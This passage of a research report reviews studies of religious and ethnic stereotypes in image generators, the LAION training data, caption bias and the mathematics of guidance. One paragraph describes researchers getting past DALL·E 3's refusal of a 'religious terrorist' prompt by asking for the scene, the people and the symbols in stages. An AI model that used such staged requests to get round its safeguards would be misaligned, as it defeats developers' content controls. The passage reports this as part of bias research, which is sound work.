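Linking Jews with money is a separate and more serious problem, because the greedy Jew is an old antisemitic caricature. The journalist's best evidence comes from prompts that differ by one word. For "Jewish capitalist", Stable Diffusion XL produced older men playing with piles of money. For "Christian capitalist" it produced men in a church, an angel and a man with stacks of paper, and for "capitalist" alone it produced a set of skyscrapers. The contrast was weaker in Copilot Designer, where "capitalist" alone also produced a fat cat on a pile of money. Its pictures for "Jewish banker" were often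 harmless, but one showed a banker with a cash register built into his body. "Jewish lawyer" and "jewish teacher" caused no particular problems.

Two other systems did better. ChatGPT used the same DALL·E 3 model as Copilot Designer, but it first asked for more detail and eventually drew people in business clothes around a table. Much of the difference must therefore come from the software around the image model. Meta's generator often drew women and people of colour, although it put turban-like wraps on many of them.

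The article shows that Copilot Designer could produce these caricatures from an ordinary prompt, and still did so a month after Microsoft had promised stronger filters. It doesn't show how often this happened, because it gives no image counts and the journalist chose which pictures to print. Microsoft has since changed the image models behind its tools, so the test is now mostly of historical interest.

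The kippahs in Park and colleagues' 2026 images are a milder sign than the black hat, since Jews from many communities wear them. But the study has no separate result on Jews and money, so it can't show whether models still link the two.

### Muslims

Maggi and colleagues found no aggressive men among their pictures of Muslims, though they thought news coverage linking Islam to terrorism could have produced some. Around the same time, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of the face of a terrorist" in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022). They generated 100 images, which they describe as showing brown faces with dark hair and beards. They print ten, picked at random, but don't report how many of the 100 fit that description.

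The two results are compatible, because they measure different probabilities:

P(threatening | "Muslim") and P(looks Middle Eastern | "terrorist")

A model can draw every terrorist as a Middle Eastern man and still draw ordinary Muslims as peaceful people. A user who asks for a picture of a Muslim family may then never notice the stereotype that someone illustrating an article on terrorism will get every time.

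There is fairly strong evidence that text-to-image models, at least older ones, mostly draw terrorists as Middle Eastern. Porikli and Porikli's labellers classed 98% of the terrorists drawn by Stable Diffusion 1.5 as Middle Eastern. For Flux-1, they report 67% in their table, with the rest white, but write in the text that both models exceeded 90%. If the table is right, the newer model has improved somewhat.

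Rewording the prompt helped little. Bianchi and colleagues tried "a terrorist from diverse cultures", but the faces still looked Middle Eastern. Even for "a white terrorist", many of the men had the same long beards.

None of these labels indicates religion. Many Middle Eastern people are Christians or Jews, and about four in five Muslims live outside the Middle East and North Africa, in countries such as Indonesia and Senegal. Stable Diffusion 2 drew all Muslims as Middle Eastern, so it also used one subgroup to represent the whole group.

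The benchmark in *Language Agents for Detecting Implicit Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Models at Scale* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2023) did include religion. The paper presents an automated tester in which a language model plans the test and calls other programs to generate and label the images. Wang, Bian and colleagues took prompts from five collections of social media text, most of it hateful, and turned them into 4,123 pairs of a description and a group, such as "terrorist" and "Middle Eastern". Only 11.5% of the pairs, about 470, concerned religion, and the rest concerned gender or race.

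For each prompt p, the stereotype score is the share of images that show the most common group g:

score(p) = max P(g | p), taken over all groups g

The score used by Wang and colleagues is 0.7 if seven out of ten images show Muslims, and also if seven show Christians, so a high score means the images are uniform but not necessarily insulting. By this measure, religion was more stereotyped than gender or race, and prompts about violence often produced images of Muslims. The paper presents both results in charts, without percentages in the text.

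Most of the models were versions of Stable Diffusion that hobbyists had adapted. Wang and colleagues also tested Midjourney on the 60 most biased pairs in their collection, which came from all three topics, and found stereotypes in 46. This result is therefore a worst case and has little to do with religion in particular.

Tests of later models are harder to interpret. *Religious Bias Landscape in Language and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes tests of DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3 with prompts such as "religious terrorist". Stable Diffusion 3 drew an armed man in traditional Middle Eastern clothes with a Christian cross. DALL·E 3 refused. The researchers got around the refusal by asking for a scene of terrorism, then for people in it, then for religious symbols. Finally, they asked the model which religion it had drawn.

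By that stage, their prompts already asked for most of the stereotype. They also kept generating until they had 50 biased images for each negative word, so the image set can't be used to calculate how often the model produces biased images. The refusal still shows that a developer can block the crudest prompts, though it doesn't show that the underlying association has disappeared.

Bianchi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion also associated nationalities with threat and poverty. Some of its pictures of "an Iraqi man" involved war, and those of "an Ethiopian man" often showed someone who looked malnourished. The paper prints two examples of each. Most Ethiopians are Christians, so the poverty in the Ethiopian pictures has more to do with how the model depicts Africa than with any religion.

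### Hindus, Sikhs and other communities in India

Most of these studies began with a researcher's idea of what might go wrong, but in *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) asked local people. They worked with universities in Mangalore and Phagwara in India, Kano in Nigeria and Cape Coast in Ghana. Over 500 people took part, nearly all of them students, with lecturers as supervisors. They used red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail.

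Participants typed a prompt and saw 12 images from several models, including versions of Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, with the model names hidden. If an image seemed harmful, they submitted it with an explanation. The project collected 26,139 prompt-image pairs. In both Indian cities, a relatively high share of submissions concerned religion.

Participants reported that the prompts "a religious Indian" and "Gods worshipped in India" produced only Hindu imagery. The researchers regard this as erasing India's about 200 million Muslims and tens of millions of Christians and Sikhs. "A religious Indian" is the fairer test, because Muslims and Sikhs worship one God and don't depict him, so a request for pictures of "Gods" already points towards Hinduism.

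The paper doesn't report how many participants saw this or which models were responsible. Even a model that matched India's population would produce some all-Hindu sets. About 80% of Indians were Hindu in the 2011 census, so if each image were an independent draw, a set of 12 would be entirely Hindu about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). Because participants tried thousands of prompts and submitted only the failures, their report is good evidence that the problem exists but not a reliable measure of how common it is.

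The Hindu pictures were inaccurate even though Hinduism was the default religion. The goddess Saraswati held a guitar instead of her veena, a traditional Indian string instrument, and often had the wrong number of hands. A request for Varaha, the boar-headed form of the god Vishnu, produced Ganesha, a different god with an elephant's head. Pictures of the festival of Diwali looked like pictures of Holi, another festival.

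Models also represented all Hindus with imagery from one region. A student in Karnataka, in the south, complained that the prompt "bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian ceremonies. "South Indian street vendor", by contrast, produced almost exclusively images of dark-skinned people.

Other complaints concerned poverty and violence. The models drew ordinary streets, homes and schools as dirty and run-down, sometimes even when the prompt suggested wealth. A prompt about an Indian child playing at a construction site produced children working there. Participants also reported that the models associated Pakistani men and Kashmiris, most of whom are Muslims, with violence. The paper gives neither the prompts nor the number of images for these two groups, so it is unclear whether the prompts mentioned violence.

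The models sometimes seemed not to recognize the names of smaller ethnic groups. Members of the Bunt community, who come from the coast around Mangalore, appeared in "tribal clothing" that a local participant found out of place. When someone in Ghana asked for "an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery", meaning a member of the Ewe people, the model drew a white man operating on a sheep, apparently because "ewe" is also the English word for a female sheep.

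Sikhs get much less attention. Several prompts in the collection mention them, including one for a Sikh man smoking at the Golden Temple in Amritsar, but the complaint there is that the model drew a forbidden act on request. The main evidence on how models draw an ordinary Sikh is still Maggi and colleagues' 20 pictures from 2022. Many Sikh men wear turbans as a religious duty, so no single picture is wrong, but together the pictures leave out Sikhs who cut their hair and all Sikh women.

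The project did not fill a similar gap for African Muslims, even though Kano is a mostly Muslim city. The findings about particular groups come from written comments, and only 0.3% of the Nigerian submissions had one, so the researchers left Nigeria out of that part of the analysis.

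## How do web captions and images tie a name to a look?

These models learned from web pictures and the short texts attached to them to give Moses a beard and a Sikh man a turban. Outsiders can follow this process step by step for the LAION collections because their creators published the method and the list of image addresses.

### From a museum page to a training set

Suppose a museum's website shows Rembrandt's *Moses Breaking the Tablets of the Law* (1659), in which a bearded man in a brown robe holds two stone slabs above his head. The image has the alt-text "Rembrandt, Moses Breaking the Tablets of the Law, 1659". Browsers display this text if the picture fails to load, screen readers read it aloud, and search engines use it to index the picture. The alt-text doesn't mention the beard, the robe or the colour of Moses's skin.

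Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has been copying web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot of about three billion pages roughly every month. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe searching these snapshots for images with an alt-text, sorting the texts by language and downloading the pictures. They discarded image files smaller than 5 KB and texts shorter than five characters, so a caption containing only the word "Moses" would be long enough to keep.

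The team then used CLIP to filter the pairs by the cosine similarity between their text and image embeddings. They dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26. This removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images and left just under 6 billion. The makers of the earlier LAION-400M collection had chosen a cut-off of 0.3 by looking at examples.

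The CLIP filter is meant to catch the many captions that have nothing to do with their pictures. But it can only compare a picture of Moses with what CLIP has learned about the name. If CLIP strongly associates "Moses" with an old man with a white beard, Rembrandt's painting will pass easily, while an unusual depiction of Moses with an equally accurate caption might not. None of the studies of CLIP filtering discussed here tested this on sacred figures.

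OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, but it has described how it gathered the 400 million image-text pairs. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the company searched for about 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. If "Moses" was one of the queries, the cap limited how many pictures that query could add, but not how similar they were.

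In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited the same kind of filter on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, a collection built much like LAION. They kept the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores and compared the data before and after. Captions that mentioned both "European" and "Christian" passed the filter relatively often, while those with "Asian" and "Christian" passed relatively rarely. These results are suggestive, but the researchers reported any combination with at least ten examples, so some were very rare. Their list of religious words covered only Christians, Jews and Muslims.

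Among about 11,000 images with a single face, the filter most often removed those of people who looked Asian, followed by those who looked white, Latino and Black. Hong and colleagues warn that a difference in removal rates doesn't prove that how CLIP represents a group caused it, because some groups' pictures may come from websites with better captions.

Language made a clearer difference. English captions passed 48% of the time, compared with 30% for the whole collection, and captions in non-Western languages generally passed less often. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 were trained on the English part of LAION-5B, so an icon of Moses on an Ethiopian church's website, captioned only in Amharic, would not have been in their training data, however good the caption was.

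### Why one painting can count hundreds of times

Rembrandt's painting probably appears on many other sites, including encyclopedias, blogs and poster shops. *LAION-400M* (2021) describes checking for duplicates only by web address and alt-text, so a copy on another site with another caption counted as a new picture.

Training minimises the average error over all image-caption pairs, so each copy of a picture counts as much as any other picture. If a collection has 500 paintings of Moses that appear once each and one famous painting that appears 500 times, half of the examples show the same face.

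Webster, Simon and colleagues searched for near neighbours among compressed CLIP embeddings of LAION's two billion English image-caption pairs in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (2023). They found roughly 700 million duplicates, about a third of the collection, and estimate that 91% of these matches were correct. A later paper, *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023), put the number of identical files at around 500 million.

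Webster and colleagues then ran the captions of 100 of the most duplicated images through Stable Diffusion, nine times each. Several captions produced exact copies of the original images. The caption for one photo of Sylvester Stallone produced the same picture every time, regardless of the random seed. Other images with many duplicates were not copied, so the number of duplicates can't be the only cause.

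Researchers still disagree about how much duplicate training images contribute to copying. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) reports that Stable Diffusion often reproduced known paintings when a prompt named the artist, and that the training images it copied tended to have more duplicates than usual. A follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), concludes that duplication is a poor predictor of copying. Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had removed duplicates, almost never copied the images that the researchers used to test this, but it still copied others.

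Exact copies of a picture matter less than a template shared by many pictures. A model can learn to give Moses the beard and robe that Rembrandt painted without ever reproducing the painting. Developers now routinely remove near-identical images from training data, as the Stable Diffusion 3 team did, according to *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024). Many pictures derived from the same work remain. A photograph of a mug or T-shirt printed with a famous painting can survive the clean-up because it differs enough from other images of the painting, yet it still shows the same face.

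De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, studied what makes a model reproduce a famous image when the prompt contains only its title. They gave five models the titles of 767 paintings, albums, films and other works, and generated ten images per title. A generated image counted as recognised if its CLIP similarity to the original was above 0.7. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, older paintings and other still images were recognised much more often than recent ones (a correlation of −0.63 between year and recognition). They suggest this is because people have reproduced the older works more often online.

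Having more related pictures in the training data only modestly helped a title bring up the right image. A distinctive title helped more, with a correlation of 0.50 for still images. *The Kiss* appears often in LAION, but its title is so ordinary that it almost never brought up Gustav Klimt's painting. By contrast, *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that every prompt naming Klimt made the same model produce *The Kiss*, even with different seeds.

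A sacred figure's name may work so well as a label because it is distinctive. "Moses" is far more distinctive than "the kiss", although it also appears in captions of the basketball player Moses Malone and the painter Grandma Moses. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic can't confirm this idea because they excluded titles that contain names. They also cite a study by van Noord and Garcia that found no evidence that iconic images have an outsized influence on these models.

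Filtering can also increase stock photos' share of a dataset. Agencies sell these staged pictures for use in articles and advertisements, usually with a literal description. In Hong and colleagues' audit, stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next. If a filter keeps 30% of all pictures but 60% of those from one site, that site's share of the data doubles.

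A photographer selling a picture of a rabbi has a reason to include a black hat or a prayer shawl, because buyers need to recognise the subject at a glance. A model trained on such pictures could learn to associate the word "rabbi" with that clothing. This is a guess, because Hong and colleagues didn't examine how stock photos show religion. Stock sites were also a fairly small category before filtering, compared with shops and personal blogs.

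### What auditors found in LAION

The first large audit appeared within weeks of LAION-400M's release. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, searched the dataset's 414 million captions for particular words and measured the share of matches that also had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or web address. The share was 34% for "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, 28% for "Latina" and 16% for "nun".

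Their word list also included "hot" and "adult", which have harmless uses, so these figures are rough. But the result for "nun" shows how a religious word can acquire a meaning that believers would not give it. LAION's automatic warning labels offered little protection, rating most of the suspicious "nun" images as unlikely to be explicit and clearly flagging only about a tenth.

The same researchers, with new colleagues, later tested whether a bigger collection would dilute such material (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023, *Into the LAION's Den*). They ran a hate-speech detector on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the two-billion-pair English collection. The share of captions flagged rose from 0.298% in the smaller collection to 0.344% in the larger one. The increase is real by the detector's measure, but it amounts to about one extra caption in every 2,000.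 The detector's developers trained it to recognise misogyny and racism, so it may miss hatred of a religion.

The larger collection also seemed to affect CLIP-style models. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested how such models matched portrait photos to labels that included "human being" and "criminal". Models trained on the larger collection chose "criminal" about five times as often for Black men and twice as often for Black women as those trained on the smaller one. LAION had also lowered its CLIP cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger collection, so size was not the only difference.

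These audits relied on searches, samples of captions and tests of trained models. They couldn't show who appears in the pictures across a whole collection.

### Two hundred million labelled people

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) filled much of that gap. The team used a September 2022 copy of the dataset, which had about 91% of the original pairs because some web addresses had stopped working. A detection program drew a box around every person it found. After discarding boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, the team had 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

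To label perceived ethnicity, they first searched the captions for country names and other words they associated with seven groups. Three vision-language models then independently labelled a sample of seven million images, and the team kept only the people all three had labelled the same way. They used these examples to train a classifier, which could also label a person "unclear", and ran it on the whole collection.

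Two people checked 648 of the classifier's results. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and the people, and was 0.654 between the two people. The classifier therefore agreed with a person almost as well as another person did, but the two people often disagreed, especially over who looked white, Latino or Middle Eastern.

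The classifier labelled more than half of the boxes "unclear" and about 28% white, roughly four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group. Well over half of the people it could classify were therefore labelled white. The team did not label anyone's religion.

#### Crime words and negative captions

Girrbach and colleagues next selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. They compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole collection, using the relative change:

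Δ = (share with crime words − share overall) / share overall

A Δ of +100% means that the group's share doubles, and −50% means that it halves.

| Perceived group | Change with crime words | 
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

At +206%, a group that made up 4% of the collection would make up about 12% of the images with crime words. White people are probably still the largest group in those images, because their share of the collection is so high. A person pictured with a crime word in the caption could also be a victim, a lawyer or a police officer rather than a criminal.

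If news photos captioned with the word "terrorist" often show Middle Eastern people, a text-to-image model may learn to associate the word with that appearance, regardless of who those people are. This fits tests in which Stable Diffusion drew nearly every "terrorist" as Middle Eastern, although the study did not report figures for that word.

The captions were also more negative. The researchers used VADER, which scores a text's mood mainly from its emotional words. Of the non-neutral captions for Middle Eastern people, 40% were negative, the highest share of any group. A sympathetic report about refugees could count as negative, so the score measures unpleasant subjects as well as hostility.

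*BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark for social bias in image models, argues that these patterns can't come simply from having too few pictures of some groups. If they did, models should leave minorities out regardless of the subject. Instead, all the models it covers tended to put groups in stereotyped roles. PixArt, which was trained on a much smaller dataset, did so to about the same degree as the larger models. This argument relies on the models' output, but it agrees with what Girrbach and colleagues found in the data.

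#### Which topics go with which people

To find out what else sets each group apart, Girrbach and colleagues had a vision-language model write a new description of every person. Other software then found recurring topics in the descriptions. For each combination of an identity i, such as Middle Eastern men, and a topic t, the team estimated the pointwise mutual information:

PMI(i, t) = log [ P(i, t) / (P(i) × P(t)) ]

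The denominator is how often the two would appear together by chance. Suppose 2% of the descriptions concern Middle Eastern men and 1% concern Islam. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.02% of descriptions. If they actually appear together in 0.2%, the ratio is 10 and the PMI, which is the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about 2.3. A PMI of zero means no association.

For Middle Eastern men, the topics with the highest scores included Islam, firearms and the military. Islam also appeared for Middle Eastern women and for South Asians of both sexes. Indian religions appeared for South Asians, and Buddhism for Southeast Asian men. Topics for white men included ice hockey, ageing and management, and those for white women included pregnancy and flowers. The researchers' summary lists no religion for white people, similar to how some older image models depicted Christians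 without a religious sign.

A topic can have high PMI with a group and still be rare in descriptions of that group. If one in a thousand descriptions overall mentions a gun, but one in a hundred descriptions of Middle Eastern men does, the association is strong, even though 99% of the descriptions of those men don't mention a gun.

The results are also partly circular. The labelling began with captions that mentioned particular countries, so the researchers expected regional culture to appear among the topics. If the classifier also relied on robes and headscarves, Middle Eastern men will look more uniformly traditional in the data than they are. Some topics are odd, such as Mormonism for Latino men and data protection for Middle Eastern women, so any single entry may be unreliable.

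### How much of this reaches the model?

Finding a pattern in the data doesn't prove that a model has learned it. Girrbach and colleagues tested whether gender patterns in the training data also appear in the images a model generates. They took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they calculated the share of women in the matching images, leaving out images that showed both sexes. Then they had Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 draw each kind of person, usually 100 times, and calculated the share of women in the generated images.

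A linear fit accounted for 64% of the variation between words in one model and 63% in the other. For CLIP models, the figure ranged from 57% to 71%, depending on the test pictures. So if a word goes with men in the captions, the model will usually draw men for it, but a substantial part of the variation has some other source. Words can also pick up associations indirectly, from other words that often appear beside them.

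The team tried the same for ethnicity, but the results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white. They did not test religion. "Rabbi" and "Moses" probably work like "sailor", since the model learns all three in the same way. But the 60 to 70% figure is for gender, and is not an estimate of the share of religious stereotypes that comes from captions.

### Do models exaggerate their data?

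Earlier studies often found that image models amplify bias, which is puzzling because training rewards a model for matching its data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that much of the apparent amplification came from comparing the wrong captions. The study covered gender and occupation, but not religion.

They compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with the LAION images whose captions mention the same occupations. Amplification was the change in distance from an even split:

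A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images, and T is the percentage in the training images. For engineers, T was 25 and G was 10, so A was 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points.

Women made up 40% of the engineers in training images whose captions stated the person's gender ("female engineer"), but only 10% in those whose captions didn't. The researchers' prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never stated gender, and 10% of the engineers the model generated were women. The model had therefore not exaggerated the gender imbalance in the images whose captions resembled the prompts.

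People tend to mention what they find unusual when they caption images. In the training data, 68% of the captions for images of female mechanics stated their gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Images of mechanics whose captions leave gender out therefore show an even smaller share of women than images of mechanics overall.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for all the occupations. Average amplification was 12.57 points with all captions and 8.66 with only captions that left gender out. It fell to 4.35 when they also chose captions worded like the prompts, and it was 0.68 when they used the training captions themselves as prompts. Some of the remaining amplification may come from CLIP's text encoder, whose effect the study couldn't isolate. Smith and colleagues still use the uncorrected engineer example, with its gap between 25% and 10%, to illustrate amplification.

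#### A thousand captions of Jesus

The same thing could happen with a sacred figure. A collection might have 1,000 captions that name Jesus. Of these, 900 don't mention his appearance, and 90% of their pictures show a European-looking man, the type that European painters and printers spread around the world. The other 100 captions state a different appearance, such as "Black Jesus" or "Korean painting of Jesus", and their pictures match.

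| Captions | Number | European-looking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance not stated | 900 | 810 | 90% |
| Another appearance stated | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 810 | 81% |

Suppose a model is given the plain prompt "Jesus" many times and draws a European-looking man in 90% of the images. An auditor who compares this with the 81% in the whole collection will report an exaggeration of 9 points. But the prompt resembles the 900 captions that don't state an appearance, and 90% of the images with those captions also show a European-looking man. If the model drew one 97% of the time, 7 points would be real amplification.

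The example also shows why adding more pictures may not change the default look. Another 100 pictures captioned "Black Jesus" would lower the European share of the whole collection from 81% to about 74%, but the share among pictures whose captions don't state an appearance would stay at 90%. The new pictures would mainly help users who type "Black Jesus". Changing the default would require varied pictures captioned only "Jesus".

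Real models separate captions less neatly than this. The embeddings of "Jesus" and "Black Jesus" are close together, so some of what a model learns from one may carry over to the other. Some writers also mention the European look explicitly, as in articles about "white Jesus". The invented numbers illustrate how the comparison can go wrong, and the true numbers for LAION could be quite different.

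### Secret data and machine-written captions

Almost all of this evidence comes from LAION and from models that are several years old. LAION-5B went offline in December 2023, after an investigation found that it contained links to child sexual abuse images. A cleaned version with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs, Re-LAION-5B, followed in 2024. It excludes 2,236 links that matched lists of known illegal material, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Removing so few links is very unlikely to have changed how the dataset depicts Moses or Muslims.

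The companies that make the leading commercial models don't publish their training data. Birhane and colleagues complained in 2023 that little was known about the data behind DALL·E and Google's Imagen, and outsiders still can't check how many pictures of rabbis the newer systems were trained on or what the captions said. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic had to use LAION-400M as a stand-in even for Stable Diffusion 2.1, because that model's exact training set isn't public. The crosses and kippahs in images from 2026 are consistent with training on the same kind of web data but don't prove it.

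Developers increasingly have a vision-language model describe each picture instead of using the text the website's owner typed. OpenAI, for example, has said that it trained DALL·E 3 mostly on such captions. A machine-written caption for Rembrandt's painting might read "an elderly man with a beard and a brown robe raises two stone tablets". Because the caption mentions the beard and the robe, a model can learn them separately from the name. That should make it easier for a user to ask for a Moses without a beard.

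The effect on the plain prompt is harder to predict. If the new caption drops the name, the model no longer learns anything about "Moses" from the painting. If it keeps the name and also describes his appearance, hardly any training captions will resemble a prompt that says only "Moses". In the example of the thousand captions, the group of 900 would shrink to almost nothing, so its 90% would no longer be a good guide to the default. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that rewriting captions to resemble users' prompts might reduce amplification, but they didn't test this.

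The captioning model can also add its own associations. One of the descriptions that Girrbach and colleagues print mentions a person's "traditional Middle Eastern attire", a white robe and headscarf. Another describes a woman in a blazer and white shirt without mentioning her origin. If these examples are typical, machine-written captions would mention people's origin mainly when they wear traditional dress. "Middle Eastern" would then appear with robes even more consistently than it does in captions written by people.

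There is some evidence that errors can build up when models pass descriptions to each other. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) repeatedly had one model describe a picture and another draw a new one from the description. In a small test that started from text, with five rounds for each emotion, the people pictured were mostly young, female-looking and light-skinned. The pictures in the larger experiments drifted in the same direction. The study didn't train a model on the results or look at religion, so it is still unknown whether machine-written captions make sacred figures more varied or less.

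## How does the system turn an association into a default picture?

Suppose that 80% of the training pictures captioned only "Moses" show a man with a white beard. A model that matched this proportion would leave the white beard out of one picture in five. Several steps between the data and the finished picture can make pictures without it much rarer. Researchers have measured some of these steps directly, mostly for gender and ethnicity, but for sacred figures most of the steps are still inferred.

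### What the text encoder stores for a name

The text encoder represents Moses's appearance only through how close the embedding of his name is to the embeddings of other phrases. If "Moses" is closer to "Moses with a white beard" than to "Moses with short dark hair", the encoder links the name to a look before the image model generates anything.

*Bias Begets Bias* (2024) reports such distances for occupations in CLIP's text embeddings. "Nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.973 with "female nurse" and 0.951 with "male nurse", while "firefighter" scores 0.919 with its female version and 0.971 with its male one. Nine of the twelve occupations were closer to the male version. The gaps are small, and cosine similarities are not percentages, so they don't predict what share of nurses a model will draw as women. The figures cover only gender, but a name like "Moses" passes through the same encoder.

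The nearest evidence on religion comes from *Fair Diffusion* (2023), which reports that CLIP associates pictures of people who look "Arab-Muslim" with unpleasant things. That test compared images with images, whereas a prompt goes through CLIP's text encoder, so the result is better evidence about CLIP as a filter for training data than about how CLIP encodes the word "Muslim" in a prompt. The label "Arab-Muslim" also merges an ethnicity with a religion.

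*LightFair* (2025) compared the bias in Stable Diffusion's text embeddings with that in its finished images. The text embeddings were already skewed, and the image network increased the skew. When the embeddings had little bias, for example because the prompt specified the trait, the network added very little. The paper measured both stages using distances in CLIP's embedding space, so any distortion in CLIP affects the measurement as well as the model.

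Replacing CLIP would probably not remove the association, because the image network can learn it too. FLUX.1, for example, has two text encoders. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) describes CLIP as supplying the overall meaning of the prompt and T5 as supplying the finer structure of its language. T5 learned from text alone, so it can place "Moses" near "Pharaoh" and "Exodus", but the image network has to learn which faces and clothes go with T5's representation of the name.

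### The same request in another language

If encoders stored only meaning, a prompt and its translation would produce similar pictures. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) tested this in *SoS* with simple prompts such as "A photo of a German person". They combined 171 cultural identities with the words "person", "woman" and "man" in three phrasings to make 1,539 English prompts. Native speakers translated these into 13 other languages, and each of seven models generated one picture per prompt, always from the same random seed.

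The title stands for "surface over semantics", where the surface is the language and script of a prompt and the semantics is its meaning. For a picture with embedding e, the score is

SoS = cos(e, m) − cos(e, s)

Here m is the average embedding of all pictures of the requested identity, across all languages, and s is the average embedding of all pictures requested in the same language, across all identities. If a picture of a German requested in Finnish has a negative score, it looks more like the other pictures requested in Finnish than like the other pictures of Germans.

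Six of the seven models had a negative average. The exception was AltDiffusion, a model built for several languages. All the averages were close to zero, between about −0.05 and 0.05. Holtermann and colleagues also report that each of the six models with negative averages had a "strong" surface tendency in at least two languages, but they defined "strong" as the lowest quarter of all model and language combinations, so some combinations were bound to qualify.

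The content of the pictures is easier to interpret. With Finnish prompts, more than 68% of the pictures from one Stable Diffusion model contained trees, often in snowy forests. With prompts in Amharic, an Ethiopian language, the descriptions of more than 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures included words such as "arid", "sandy" or "bush". Even AltDiffusion put a sari in more than 16% of its pictures for Hindi prompts, although those prompts asked for people of all 171 identities.

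Holtermann and colleagues traced part of this effect to the text encoder. An encoder processes a prompt in a stack of layers, and the image network normally receives only the final result. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky 3, they instead gave the image network the output of every fourth layer. Pictures made from the early layers showed only a slight pull towards the language, except for Amharic in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the pull generally grew in later layers. In Kandinsky 3, the European languages moved back towards neutral from layer 20 onwards, while most of the Asian languages moved further away. The researchers suggest that an encoder with little training in a language identifies the language more reliably than the meaning of the words.

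The study didn't include religious groups, but its results could matter to people who share a language with a larger religious community, such as Arabic-speaking Christians or Hindi-speaking Muslims. A Muslim in Delhi who asks in Hindi for a picture of a wedding may get the clothes and decorations of a Hindu wedding, because the model associates Hindi mostly with Hindus.

### From a range of pictures to one picture

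While a picture of Moses is still almost pure noise, the network's estimate has the smallest average error if it blends the possible looks. As the noise decreases, the estimate settles on one look, which depends largely on the starting noise. Without guidance, a perfectly trained network would give Moses the white beard in 80% of pictures.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, investigated when during generation a model settles on the usual feature. They trained a small model on pictures of handwritten digits in which 90% of the examples of each digit had the same background colour. Adding fresh noise midway through generating a new digit affected how often the usual colour appeared, but adding it at the very start or very end made almost no difference. A face is far more complicated than a coloured background, so the model could settle on a beard at a different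 point.

The share of men in Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" also rose with the number of steps, ranging from 94.9% to 98.7%. Roos and colleagues think the errors from taking a few large steps push some pictures towards rarer results. The same trained model can therefore have different default shares, depending on how someone runs it.

### What guidance does to an 80-to-20 split

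Most systems apply guidance with a method from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). At every step, the network makes one estimate v(x | c) for the noisy picture x with the prompt c, and another estimate v(x) with an empty prompt. The system then exaggerates the difference between them:

guided estimate = v(x) + γ [v(x | c) − v(x)]

γ is the guidance strength. At γ = 1 the system uses the estimate for the prompt, and above 1 it goes further in the same direction. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives default strengths of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2. Some papers use a scale that is lower by one, so a strength of 2 in those papers is 3 here.

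Ideally, guidance would change the distribution of pictures to

p_γ(x | c) ∝ p(x) × [p(x | c) / p(x)]^γ

The ratio in the brackets compares how likely a picture is with the prompt and without it. Suppose there are only two looks, a Moses with a white beard and one without, split 80 to 20 given the prompt. Suppose also that the two looks are equally common when there is no prompt. At strength 3, their relative weights are

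white beard: 0.5 × (0.8 / 0.5)³ = 2.048

no white beard: 0.5 × (0.2 / 0.5)³ = 0.032

The white beard's share is 2.048 / 2.080, or about 98.5%, which leaves 1.5% for the other look. For a user who makes ten pictures, the chance that all ten have the beard rises from about 11% to about 86%. The model can still produce the other look, but most such users would not see it.

The result depends heavily on how common each look is without the prompt. In this table, the prompt alone always gives the first look an 80% share:

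| First look's share without a prompt | Its share at strength 3 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.98% |
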